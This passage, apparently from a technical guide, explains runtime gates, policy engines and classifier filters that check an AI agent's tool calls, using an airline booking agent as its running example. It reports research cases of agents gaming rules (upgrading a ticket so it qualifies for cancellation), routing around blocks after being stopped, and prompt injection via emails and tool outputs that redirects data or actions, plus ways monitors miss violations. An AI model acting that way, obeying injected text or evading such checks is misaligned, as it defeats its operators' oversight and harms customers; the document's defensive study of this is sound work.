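The *route* condition fails if, for example, the agent can also issue refunds through a second tool or run code with the database password. Agents that write and run their own commands are the hardest case. A one-line command can start a script that reads files and sends them over the network, and the text of the command may not show this.

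For the *state* condition, the gate relies on whatever the database contains. If the booking system stores times in the wrong time zone, the gate will apply the 24-hour rule incorrectly every time. An agent that can edit the records a gate relies on can also make an otherwise forbidden action permissible. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent upgraded a ticket to business class and then cancelled it, since business tickets qualify for cancellation. A gate that looked up the cabin just before the cancellation would have found a business ticket and allowed the action.

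That run also shows how hard it can be to get the *rule* right. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the agent full marks. An airline would have to decide whether to allow the workaround and write that down. Language models can draft formal rules from a written policy, but the drafts need checking because the gate will enforce any mistake in them every time. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of such translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

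The last condition concerns what a gate does when it crashes or times out. A gate that then allows the action *fails open*, and one that blocks it *fails closed*. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a bug in a gate does not stop legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the guarantee is lost whenever a gate crashes or times out. An airline's gates could time out during a snowstorm, when thousands of passengers cancel at once and the database responds slowly. Failing closed keeps the guarantee but stops eligible passengers from cancelling until someone fixes the fault. An airline might fail closed for refunds and open for seat changes.

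### What gates did for an airline agent

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested simple gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They first ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, five times on each task without gates. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong, but no tool had returned an error and nothing in the agent's record of the conversation showed a problem.

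Adding four gates, which can read the database but not change it, raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with new random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts instead of 8%.

Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance.

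The gates were very uneven in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. A gate's *precision* is the share of its blocks that stopped a call the correct solution also avoids:

| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that does not qualify | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent has not looked up | 90 | 78% |
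| Baggage | Wrong baggage charges, or removing bags | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate updates and only 2 wrong ones, so it was worse than no gate. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the benefit and was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Even the passenger-count gate, which had no errors, didn't raise the number of completed tasks. After a correct block, the agent still has to find the right action, and it often fails to do so.

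The cancellation gate did best in a task where the customer gives false information to get a refund. With the gates, the agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them. The gate looks up the booking itself, so the lie has no effect on it. A clearer system prompt would probably not have helped here, because the agent had the wrong facts. It might have helped with the other failures, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this. They also did not separate the effect of the block from that of the message explaining it, which may have told the agent how to proceed.

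The evidence that the gates help is weaker for gpt-5.2, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, so this model also proposed actions that broke the rules. On three tasks, the gates lowered its success rate. Newer models may propose fewer forbidden actions and so gain less from the gates, but an airline would still want the gates to block the ones that remain.

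Gates add little where the tools already check the rules. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. With gates added, the number of successful runs went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference within the range of chance and partly due to a bug in one of the gates. On another benchmark, which tests general function calling, the gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks. An airline that controls its booking software could therefore put the cancellation rule inside the cancellation function and skip the separate gate. A gate is more useful when the airline can't change the tool, for instance because another company supplies it.

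Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline policy but tested the set of four on the same 50 tasks they had used to choose it. A fairer test would fix the gates first and then use new tasks. The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and it was 30 points on eight tasks where this type of failure was common.

### AgentSpec, Soteria and Tether

Gates written as separate pieces of code become hard to manage as the number of rules grows. Several research systems instead provide a language for writing rules and a shared program that enforces them. These systems differ in what their rules can refer to and in how strong their guarantees are.

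*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has the simplest format. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the airline, the trigger could be a refund, the condition that it exceeds $500, and the response a request for human confirmation. A response can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. The developers built versions for household robots, self-driving cars and agents that run code. A rule in this format is easy to read, but it guarantees only that the chosen response will run whenever the trigger and condition match.

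Soteria, from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, uses rules that can cover a whole sequence of tool calls. One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling any reservation, to check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Another requires a refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so that the agent can't invent the amount. The researchers had a language model draft the rules, then checked them by hand against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline.

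Soteria also checks the agent's plan before anything runs:

1. The agent writes a plan in a small programming language, with a branch for each possible result, such as "booked within 24 hours" and "booked earlier".
2. An automated verifier tests whether every call in the plan has valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it follows the rules.
3. If the plan fails, the agent revises it, up to eight times. After that, it continues with the best plan it has.
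4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each real tool call against the rules and blocks violations, whether or not the agent is following its plan.

Step 2 can handle some duties that a gate cannot enforce. In one set of file-handling tasks, a rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes. A gate can't make the agent read the file later, but the verifier can reject a plan if any path leaves out the reading. The monitor checks for unmet duties at the end of the task, but by then it can only report them.

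*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Google DeepMind, is for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. The paper gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The upload commands are identical, but the second should fail. Tether attaches a label such as "public" or "sensitive" to each file, and the label follows the data when the agent copies it. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a temporary layer over the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow everything the command did.

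Tether's rules are written in Lean, a proof-checking language, so Sistla and colleagues could prove that seven statements about the 24 rules hold for runs of any length. One is that secret data never reaches the agent. The proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did. The researchers tested this assumption with generated programs and an attacking agent, which succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version of Tether and in none against the third.

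| | AgentSpec | Soteria | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules refer to | A triggering event and a condition | The sequence of tool calls and results | Labels on files, network addresses and the agent's own context |
| Guarantee | The chosen response follows when a rule matches | No tool call breaks a written rule, if the tools behave as described | Proved statements about every run, if the tracing misses nothing |
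| Task success | 50% on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini | 60% on the same tasks | Not measured |

Both success rates come from He and colleagues, who translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format and ran it as a competitor. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The results for all four models on the 50 airline tasks were:

| Success without a violation | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
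|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34% | 28% | 30% | 52% |
| AgentSpec | 50% | 36% | 26% | 56% |
| Soteria | 60% | 62% | 70% | 88% |

Soteria had no violations with any model, and AgentSpec had between 7 and 21. But Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that the experimenters used to count violations, so a perfect score was expected. The score confirms that the monitor works, but it doesn't show whether the rules capture the airline's policy. He and colleagues also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

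Soteria's lead over AgentSpec may be smaller than in the table, at least for GPT-5.4-mini. In a repeat with five runs and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost roughly two to seven times as much as AgentSpec on the airline tasks, mostly because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer writes.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recordings of coding agents, so they could measure what it blocked but not whether an agent would have recovered from being blocked. Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 17 of these, a command had searched every file on the machine, including secret ones, so Tether had to treat the agent as having read the secrets.

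Tether's scope doesn't yet include data that moves through databases or background processes, though it can block them entirely. Rules about the movement of data also can't catch an agent that deliberately puts a fault into a program it is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other would require a judgement about content. They also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so the error rates on unfamiliar work could be higher.

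### Separating instructions from data

The gates described so far check an agent's proposed action, regardless of what led to it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to stop prompt injection earlier by separating the user's trusted instructions from the untrusted data the agent reads. A model that receives only the user's request writes the plan as a short program. Emails, web pages and documents can supply values for that program but can't add steps to it.

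Suppose an airline employee asks an agent to find the hotel's latest email and send the hotel a list of stranded passengers. If the email contains a hidden order to delete all bookings, the order has no effect because the plan has no step for deleting anything. But the attacker could instead put a false address in the email to get the agent to send the list there. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call. A rule could allow the agent to send passenger data only to addresses from the airline's own records.

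*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the system functions an agent can use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message. CaMeL doesn't require changing the model, so a company that rents its model can use it. Its main technical weakness is that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python. Features such as types that can change while a program runs make the plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data goes.

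CaMeL also doesn't protect against false data. If a passenger uploads a forged hospital letter, instructions in the letter can't make the agent issue a refund, but a plan that includes "refund if the letter confirms an illness" will still go wrong. The design suits tasks that the agent can plan from the request alone. An agent that needs to read a document to decide what to do next gives that document some control over its actions.

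### Commercial products

Companies can now buy rule enforcement as part of a platform for running agents. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, launched in late 2025, runs outside the model and accepts or rejects each tool call the model proposes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says customers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for specifying who may do what. Cedar is meant to be readable by people and simple enough for software to analyse. AWS argues that enforcement can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

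The enforcement applies to all tool traffic that goes through a component called the Gateway, so the route condition applies to this commercial product too. If an airline connects its booking system to the Gateway but leaves an older connection open to the agent, the policies don't cover the older connection.

A Cedar policy is checked against one request at a time, so it can't by itself add up a day's payments. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a second language whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). AgentCore Policy supports Dogwood rules. The airline could use them to limit total payments or require an identity check before any refund. Sistla and colleagues, who are promoting a competing approach, object that Dogwood examines a log of events and doesn't keep labels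 on files. To catch a secret that an agent copies several times before uploading it, a rule has to account for each copy.

NVIDIA's OpenShell confines an agent to certain files and network addresses, which makes it suitable for coding agents. It could stop the airline's agent from contacting an unknown server, but it couldn't separate allowed refunds from forbidden ones, because both go to the same booking system. The airline would still need a gate that checks the ticket.

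### When a block leaves the agent stuck

Critics of gates object that blocking an action prevents one harm but doesn't complete the customer's task. The agent may be halfway through a rebooking when the gate blocks the next step. It may then give up, try the same call again or look for a way around the rule. Reddy and colleagues saw an agent keep retrying blocked calls in an airline task, and it failed all five attempts at the task.

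Dantas and colleagues call the loss caused by such failures the "verifier tax". They cite a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody had replicated that study. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, however, simple gates raised the number of completed tasks. The difference may depend on whether the agent has a permitted alternative and whether the gate's message helps it find one.

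Wang and Wei (2025), working with the two other developers of AgentSpec, point out in *PROBGUARD* that a rule against collisions is little use to a self-driving car once a crash is unavoidable. Their monitor uses past runs to estimate the chance that an agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls too low. With household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the usual task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. Because the monitor relies on estimated probabilities, it can't offer the guarantee of a fixed rule.

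Soteria addresses the objection by giving the agent a verified plan in advance. This, He and colleagues argue, makes the agent less likely to take a path that ends in a block, and lets it return to the plan's remaining steps if it does stray. In the airline tests, adding the monitor to an agent that already had a plan didn't reduce the share of tasks it completed, including those completed with violations. That share rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

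This is good evidence that an agent can still complete tasks when some of its actions are blocked, but weaker evidence that the plan is the reason. He et al. added the components one after another and never tested their monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which has no plan. GPT-5.4-mini also completed 60% of the tasks with AgentSpec, though it broke rules in some of them.

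The plan helped less on the longer file-handling tasks. Without any gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of them, but only 12% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 19%, all without a violation. Soteria therefore increased the number of tasks completed without a violation but reduced the number completed overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the violations are, since skipping a check on a file is less serious than paying the wrong person.

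Agents can also get stuck without a gate. In the retail tests, Opus 4.6 handed 23 tasks to human staff without making the change the customer needed. In one of them, an exchange, it had already found the customer, the order and the replacement product. It completed the exchange when it had a plan that named the next step.

An airline can get some of the benefit without formal verification. Its gate can return a specific reason for a refusal and the options that remain, such as changing the flight instead of cancelling it. After two or three refusals of the same call, the software can pass the conversation to staff, along with a list of changes the agent has already made. When actions belong together, such as cancelling one flight and booking another, the gate can check them all before the first runs. The passenger with the uninsured ticket needs none of these measures, because the correct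 outcome is a refusal.

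## Classifiers that decide whether to block

The cancellation gate works because the booking system records the time of purchase, the cabin and the insurance. Other rules depend on facts that no database holds. Ray's example is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list, but it has nowhere to look up whether the text contains personal data. A search for number patterns would find most passport numbers but miss "the woman in 14C who had the seizure", which identifies a passenger to anyone who was on the flight.

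"Gives medical advice" is just as hard to check with a lookup. If a passenger asks whether she can fly ten days after an operation, the agent may explain when the airline requires a doctor's certificate, but it should not tell her that she has healed enough to travel. Both replies could use much the same words. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk medical queries for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They argue that such queries are too realistic for keyword filters but too dangerous to treat as ordinary medical questions.

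For rules like these, a deployer can use a *classifier gate*, which uses a model's score to decide whether to block. The model can be a small one trained for this purpose or a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

### From a score to a decision

The classifier reads a piece of text and returns a score *s*, often between 0 and 1. The gate compares the score with a threshold *θ* and blocks the text if *s* ≥ *θ*. If an email scores 0.62 for personal data, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 sends it. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false-block rate.

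A threshold set for one product does not carry over to another, because products score text on different scales. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tested safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, OpenAI's moderation service returns a continuous score from 0 to 1, Microsoft's a whole number from 0 to 7, and Google's a whole number from 0 to 3. Lakera, a security company, returns one of five confidence levels. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. For example, only 60% of the texts that score 0.9 could be real violations.

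The gate can examine the user's message, a proposed tool call, the tool's response or the final reply. Which of these it should examine depends on the rule. The passenger's question about her operation is acceptable, so a check for medical advice has to examine the reply. A check for personal data in emails has to examine the tool call, because a tool sends the email and its text may never appear in the reply.

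### How often a block is right

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 break a rule. Its classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocks, about 8%, are correct. The classifier blocks about 11 acceptable requests for every violation it catches. It seems accurate, but acceptable requests outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

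If *π* is the share of requests that are violations, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

*π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

With ten times as many violations, 48% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. If there were still only 1,000 violations, it would need a false-block rate of about 0.09% for half its blocks to be correct. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and on such a test 99% of this classifier's blocks would be correct. A deployer therefore can't use a benchmark to predict what share of blocks will be correct without estimating how common violations are in its own traffic.

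### How errors add up over several steps

A gate that misses few violations can still let one through if an agent makes many attempts. Suppose an agent tries to send personal data in ten emails, and the gate misses 5% of violations. If the misses are independent, the chance that the gate catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one email gets through.

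The misses may not be independent. If all ten emails contain the same sentence, the classifier will probably score them similarly and either catch or miss them all, so the chance that something gets through could be closer to 5%. A deployer can set a per-step limit without assuming independence by dividing the total risk it accepts by the number of steps. For example, a miss rate of at most 0.5% per step keeps the chance of any miss in ten steps at or below 5%.

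False blocks accumulate in the same way. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate tool calls, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls has about a 39% chance of at least one false block, again assuming independence.

Blocking whenever either of two classifiers flags something can reduce misses compared with using one, but the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap. If each has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%, the pair's miss rate can be from 0% to 10%, and its false-block rate from 1% to 2%. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

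### The best attainable trade-off

For a single decision, there is a limit to how well any gate can do with the information it has. Ray derives the limit from a 1933 result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. The gate should compare how often violations produce a given score with how often acceptable actions produce it, and block the scores with the highest ratio first. Take a classifier with just three scores:

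| Score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| Medium | 25% | 9% | 2.8 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

Blocking only high scores gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 1%. Blocking medium scores too lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 10%. To get a miss rate of 10%, the gate can block all high scores and a random 80% of medium ones, for a false-block rate of 8.2%. No rule that uses only these three scores can achieve a 10% miss rate with fewer false blocks.

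Giving the classifier more information, such as the whole conversation instead of the tool call alone, can improve the trade-off. The best possible gate can't get worse, because it could always ignore the extra text, but a particular model may not use that text well. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, who had authority to give it, and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which had none. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave both calls the same score in every pair.

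### Setting a threshold to limit misses

A deployer usually doesn't know the shares in such a table. It can still choose a threshold that limits the miss rate by using a method called *conformal calibration*:

1. Collect *n* examples of real violations.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target miss rate *τ*, calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)*τ*, rounded down.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.

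With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next violation is of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The gate misses it only if the score falls in one of the five positions below the threshold, and the probability of that is at most 5%. This argument works for any classifier, but a bad one ends up with a threshold that blocks many acceptable actions.

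If *k* is 0, no threshold can support the target, and the method blocks everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 examples of violations, and the 0.5% target for ten steps needs at least 199. Companies may find it hard to collect that many when the failure is rare.

Ray ran into this limit with 23 judge models. They scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray chose the threshold on half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 violations. At a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. A better judge can meet the same target with fewer false blocks. On a separate, small set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10%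 target with 3% false blocks, compared with 58% for a 3-billion-parameter judge.

The limit on the miss rate is an average over the sets of examples the deployer might have collected, so the threshold from one set can miss more violations than the limit allows. The limit also holds only if future violations resemble the collected ones. Someone who can manipulate the text a classifier reads can raise its miss rate above the limit.

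### What the agent does after a block

All of this arithmetic treats the agent's actions as fixed, but a blocked agent does something else next, which may be harmless or another violation. Ray proves that a deployer can't always predict which from runs recorded without a gate. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them and receive identical scores from the classifier, yet after a block the first stops and the second tries a different forbidden action. The second needs more blocking to stay safe, but the deployer can't tell the two apart from the recorded runs.

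A gate can block fewer acceptable actions, at the same risk of a violation, if it uses its scores from earlier attempts. Ray calculated the minimum number a gate would have to block in a small mathematical model where a blocked agent gets one more try and the chance of a violation is kept at 5%. A gate with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14 acceptable actions per task on average. A gate that also used its earlier scores blocked only 0.55, because a retry after a highly suspicious first attempt was much more likely to be a violation. The model is artificial, and the size of the difference would vary between real agents.

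Ray also ran an agent with gates in place, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 on 949 AgentDojo episodes that each combined a task with a prompt injection. A judge scored every proposed tool call, and the gate dropped calls that scored at or above the threshold.

| | No gate | 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 3B judge, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
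| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge cut successful attacks by 91%, but it did so by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The gate with the 7B judge interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the whole test. The two gates used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller judge is safer.

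In a repeat on 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. In those five, the block led the agent to act differently, and another attack then worked. With the 7B judge as the gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it, so it led to almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

All of these were small open models. Even without a gate, the agent failed three quarters of the tasks under attack. Ray notes that such a small agent solves fewer tasks than a leading one and is harder to hijack. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current commercial agents, but a deployer can run the same comparison on its own agent.

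### Tools a deployer can run or configure

OpenAI's Moderation API is a free classifier for text and images. Unlike the Fable classifiers, it blocks nothing. It returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. A deployer can request the scores together with a model's reply, but the model still writes the reply as usual, and the application has to check the result before displaying it. OpenAI calls the scores "signals for your application's policy". The service also has some features that are easy to overlook:

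- It covers tool-call arguments and tool outputs in the conversation, but not the names or descriptions of the tools.
- When a reply streams to the user, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. An application that needs to block has to hold back the text.
- A refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.
- The result can contain an error instead of a score, so the deployer has to decide whether the gate then fails open or closed.
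- OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, which can make an old threshold wrong.

The service's 13 categories don't include personal data or medical advice, so it can't enforce either of the airline's rules. Its accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that in the company's September 2024 tests, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. This measure is high if the classifier can catch most violations while most of its flags remain correct.

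The airline could use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025, for its own rules. The deployer supplies a written policy, such as a definition of medical advice with examples of what staff may say, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. To change a rule, the deployer edits the policy instead of training a new classifier.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested both models on texts that each came with several policies, and counted a text as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model, 43.2%. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that the safeguard models can take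 a lot of time and computing power. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends them where speed matters less than "high-quality, explainable labels", or where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

Llama Guard, from Meta, is an older family of open classifiers that a deployer can run on its own machines. The first version was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta trained further to label conversations, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, is a framework in which a developer writes the steps of a conversation and decides where to call a classifier and what to do with its output. In an example from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, the application refuses to respond if OpenAI's service flags a message, and it also compares the violence score with a limit of 0.5 set by the developer.

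Cloud companies offer filters that deployers configure rather than program. Microsoft Foundry can check user input and final output and, in preview, tool calls and tool responses. It can look for harmful content and, also in preview, for personal data and tool calls that don't match what the user asked for. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes settings that a deployer could easily get wrong. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the airline configures checks only for messages and replies, nothing scans the tool calls. A filter on a model can either label content or block it, but a filter on an agent always blocks, so the airline can't first run it in observe mode. "Low" is the strictest severity setting because it flags everything from low severity upwards, but the page calls it the "least restrictive".

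These products increasingly combine classifiers with the exact rules described in the previous section. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, describes a policy engine underneath Foundry's guardrails that applies fixed rules, classifiers and language model judgements. For the email rule, a program could check the recipient first and call the classifier only if the address is not on the approved list. That would remove every false block on emails to approved recipients without adding any misses.

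### Measured errors and delay

Companies that sell filters usually choose their own tests, so comparisons on the same items are more informative. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, from seven public safety benchmarks and gave them to general language models used as moderators.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
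| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B misses few harmful items because it flags almost everything. Hu also tested four dedicated classifiers, leaving out a benchmark on moral judgements that the classifiers were not designed for. They flagged fewer harmless items on average than the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful ones and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were outside its intended scope. A deployer who assumed the filter covered every type of harm would still let that content through.

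The best model depends on how common violations are and how bad each type of error is. At these error rates, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, Qwen2.5 32B would be a better choice than GPT-5.4-mini only if a miss were over 800 times as bad as a false block. That could be true of leaked passport numbers but probably not of rude language. The false-block rates would likely be lower in ordinary traffic, because some of the benchmarks contain harmless items designed to resemble harmful ones.

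Sending doubtful cases to staff helps if the model's confidence shows which cases are doubtful. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5 32B got 13.6% of all items wrong, but only 4.4% of the half on which it was most confident. OLMo 2 7B still got 24.7% of its more confident half wrong. All six open general models were overconfident. A simple rescaling of their scores corrected much of this, but did not change their decisions or their ranking of the items.

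Results also differ by the type of text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 classifiers on prompts, written reasoning and final replies in English and Chinese. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. PolyGuard-8B scored 91% on prompts and 84% on replies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 73% and 66%, and the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 scored lower, at 67% and 63%. Most of the correct answers came from a majority vote among three language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

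A classifier that blocks requests or actions also has to be fast. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts the network delay of hosted moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds, so an agent that waits for a check on each of 20 tool calls would lose two to six seconds. Running the classifier locally avoids this delay, but *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), which studies filters for medical software, notes that models with 7 billion or more parameters need dedicated graphics processors and generate their answers one piece at a time. Both papers propose their own small, fast filters, which is a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of slower ones.

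Writing out its reasoning makes a classifier slower still and may not make it more accurate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained classifiers with and without reasoning from the same base model and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The label-only version also caught far more violations when false alarms were strictly limited. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, so it may still help with an unusual written policy, the task gpt-oss-safeguard is meant for.

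### Checking whether a reply has support

A filter for harmful content would not catch a false promise to a customer, so some products compare the reply with a source. The check in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, needs a reference text and the user's question. It calculates one score for *grounding*, meaning whether the source supports the reply, and one for relevance to the question. Here a low score is bad, so the check blocks a reply that scores below the threshold, and raising the threshold blocks more replies.

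Suppose the airline gives the check its fare conditions as the reference. If the agent writes that basic economy tickets are refundable for a week, the reply should get a low grounding score because it contradicts the conditions. But the agent might write, "You can cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund." The conditions support that sentence, though it is misleading for a passenger who booked three days ago. The check could catch this problem only if its reference also included the booking record.

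The check also doesn't verify that the source is right. An outdated help page will support an outdated answer, and a correct answer may fail if the application retrieved the wrong page. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the service's Classic tier doesn't support conversations, though the Standard tier does. Microsoft's version is in preview and works for models but not yet for agents, so an airline that added it to an agent's guardrail would get no check.

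For common questions, the airline can avoid the problem by not generating an answer. OpenAI suggests matching a customer's question to an existing support article and returning that instead. The customer then sees only text that the airline has approved, although the software can still choose the wrong article.

### Why a good offline grader may be unfit to block

hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* advises deployers almost never to use a slow or inconsistent language model judge to block live requests, even if they already use it to grade test conversations. An offline grader can take a minute over each conversation because no one is waiting for it. The same delay at runtime would affect every customer, including the great majority whose requests are fine.

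Errors also matter less offline, because the evaluator wants an average and can correct it. Suppose a judge has a miss rate *m* of 10% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 3%, which the airline has estimated by having staff label a sample. The judge flags 50 of 1,000 test conversations, or 5%. The true failure rate is then approximately

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) = (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

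The airline gets a usable estimate because it can correct for the false alarms, which make up about 29 of the 50 flags. It can't make that correction for an individual customer. If the airline used this judge to decide which of 100,000 conversations a day to block, it would wrongly block nearly 3,000 of them.

A slow judge can still help if it examines only a few cases. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its own reasoning model should assess. In the earlier example, the fast classifier flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 requests. Suppose a slower judge re-examines only those, with a miss rate of 5%, a false-block rate of 10%, and errors unrelated to the first classifier's. It would confirm 855 of the 900 real violations and 999 of the 9,990 false alarms. About 46% of the remaining blocks would be correct, up from 8%, but 45 more violations would be missed. About 99% of requests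 would not have to wait for the slow judge. The improvement would be smaller if the judge tended to make errors on the same requests as the classifier.

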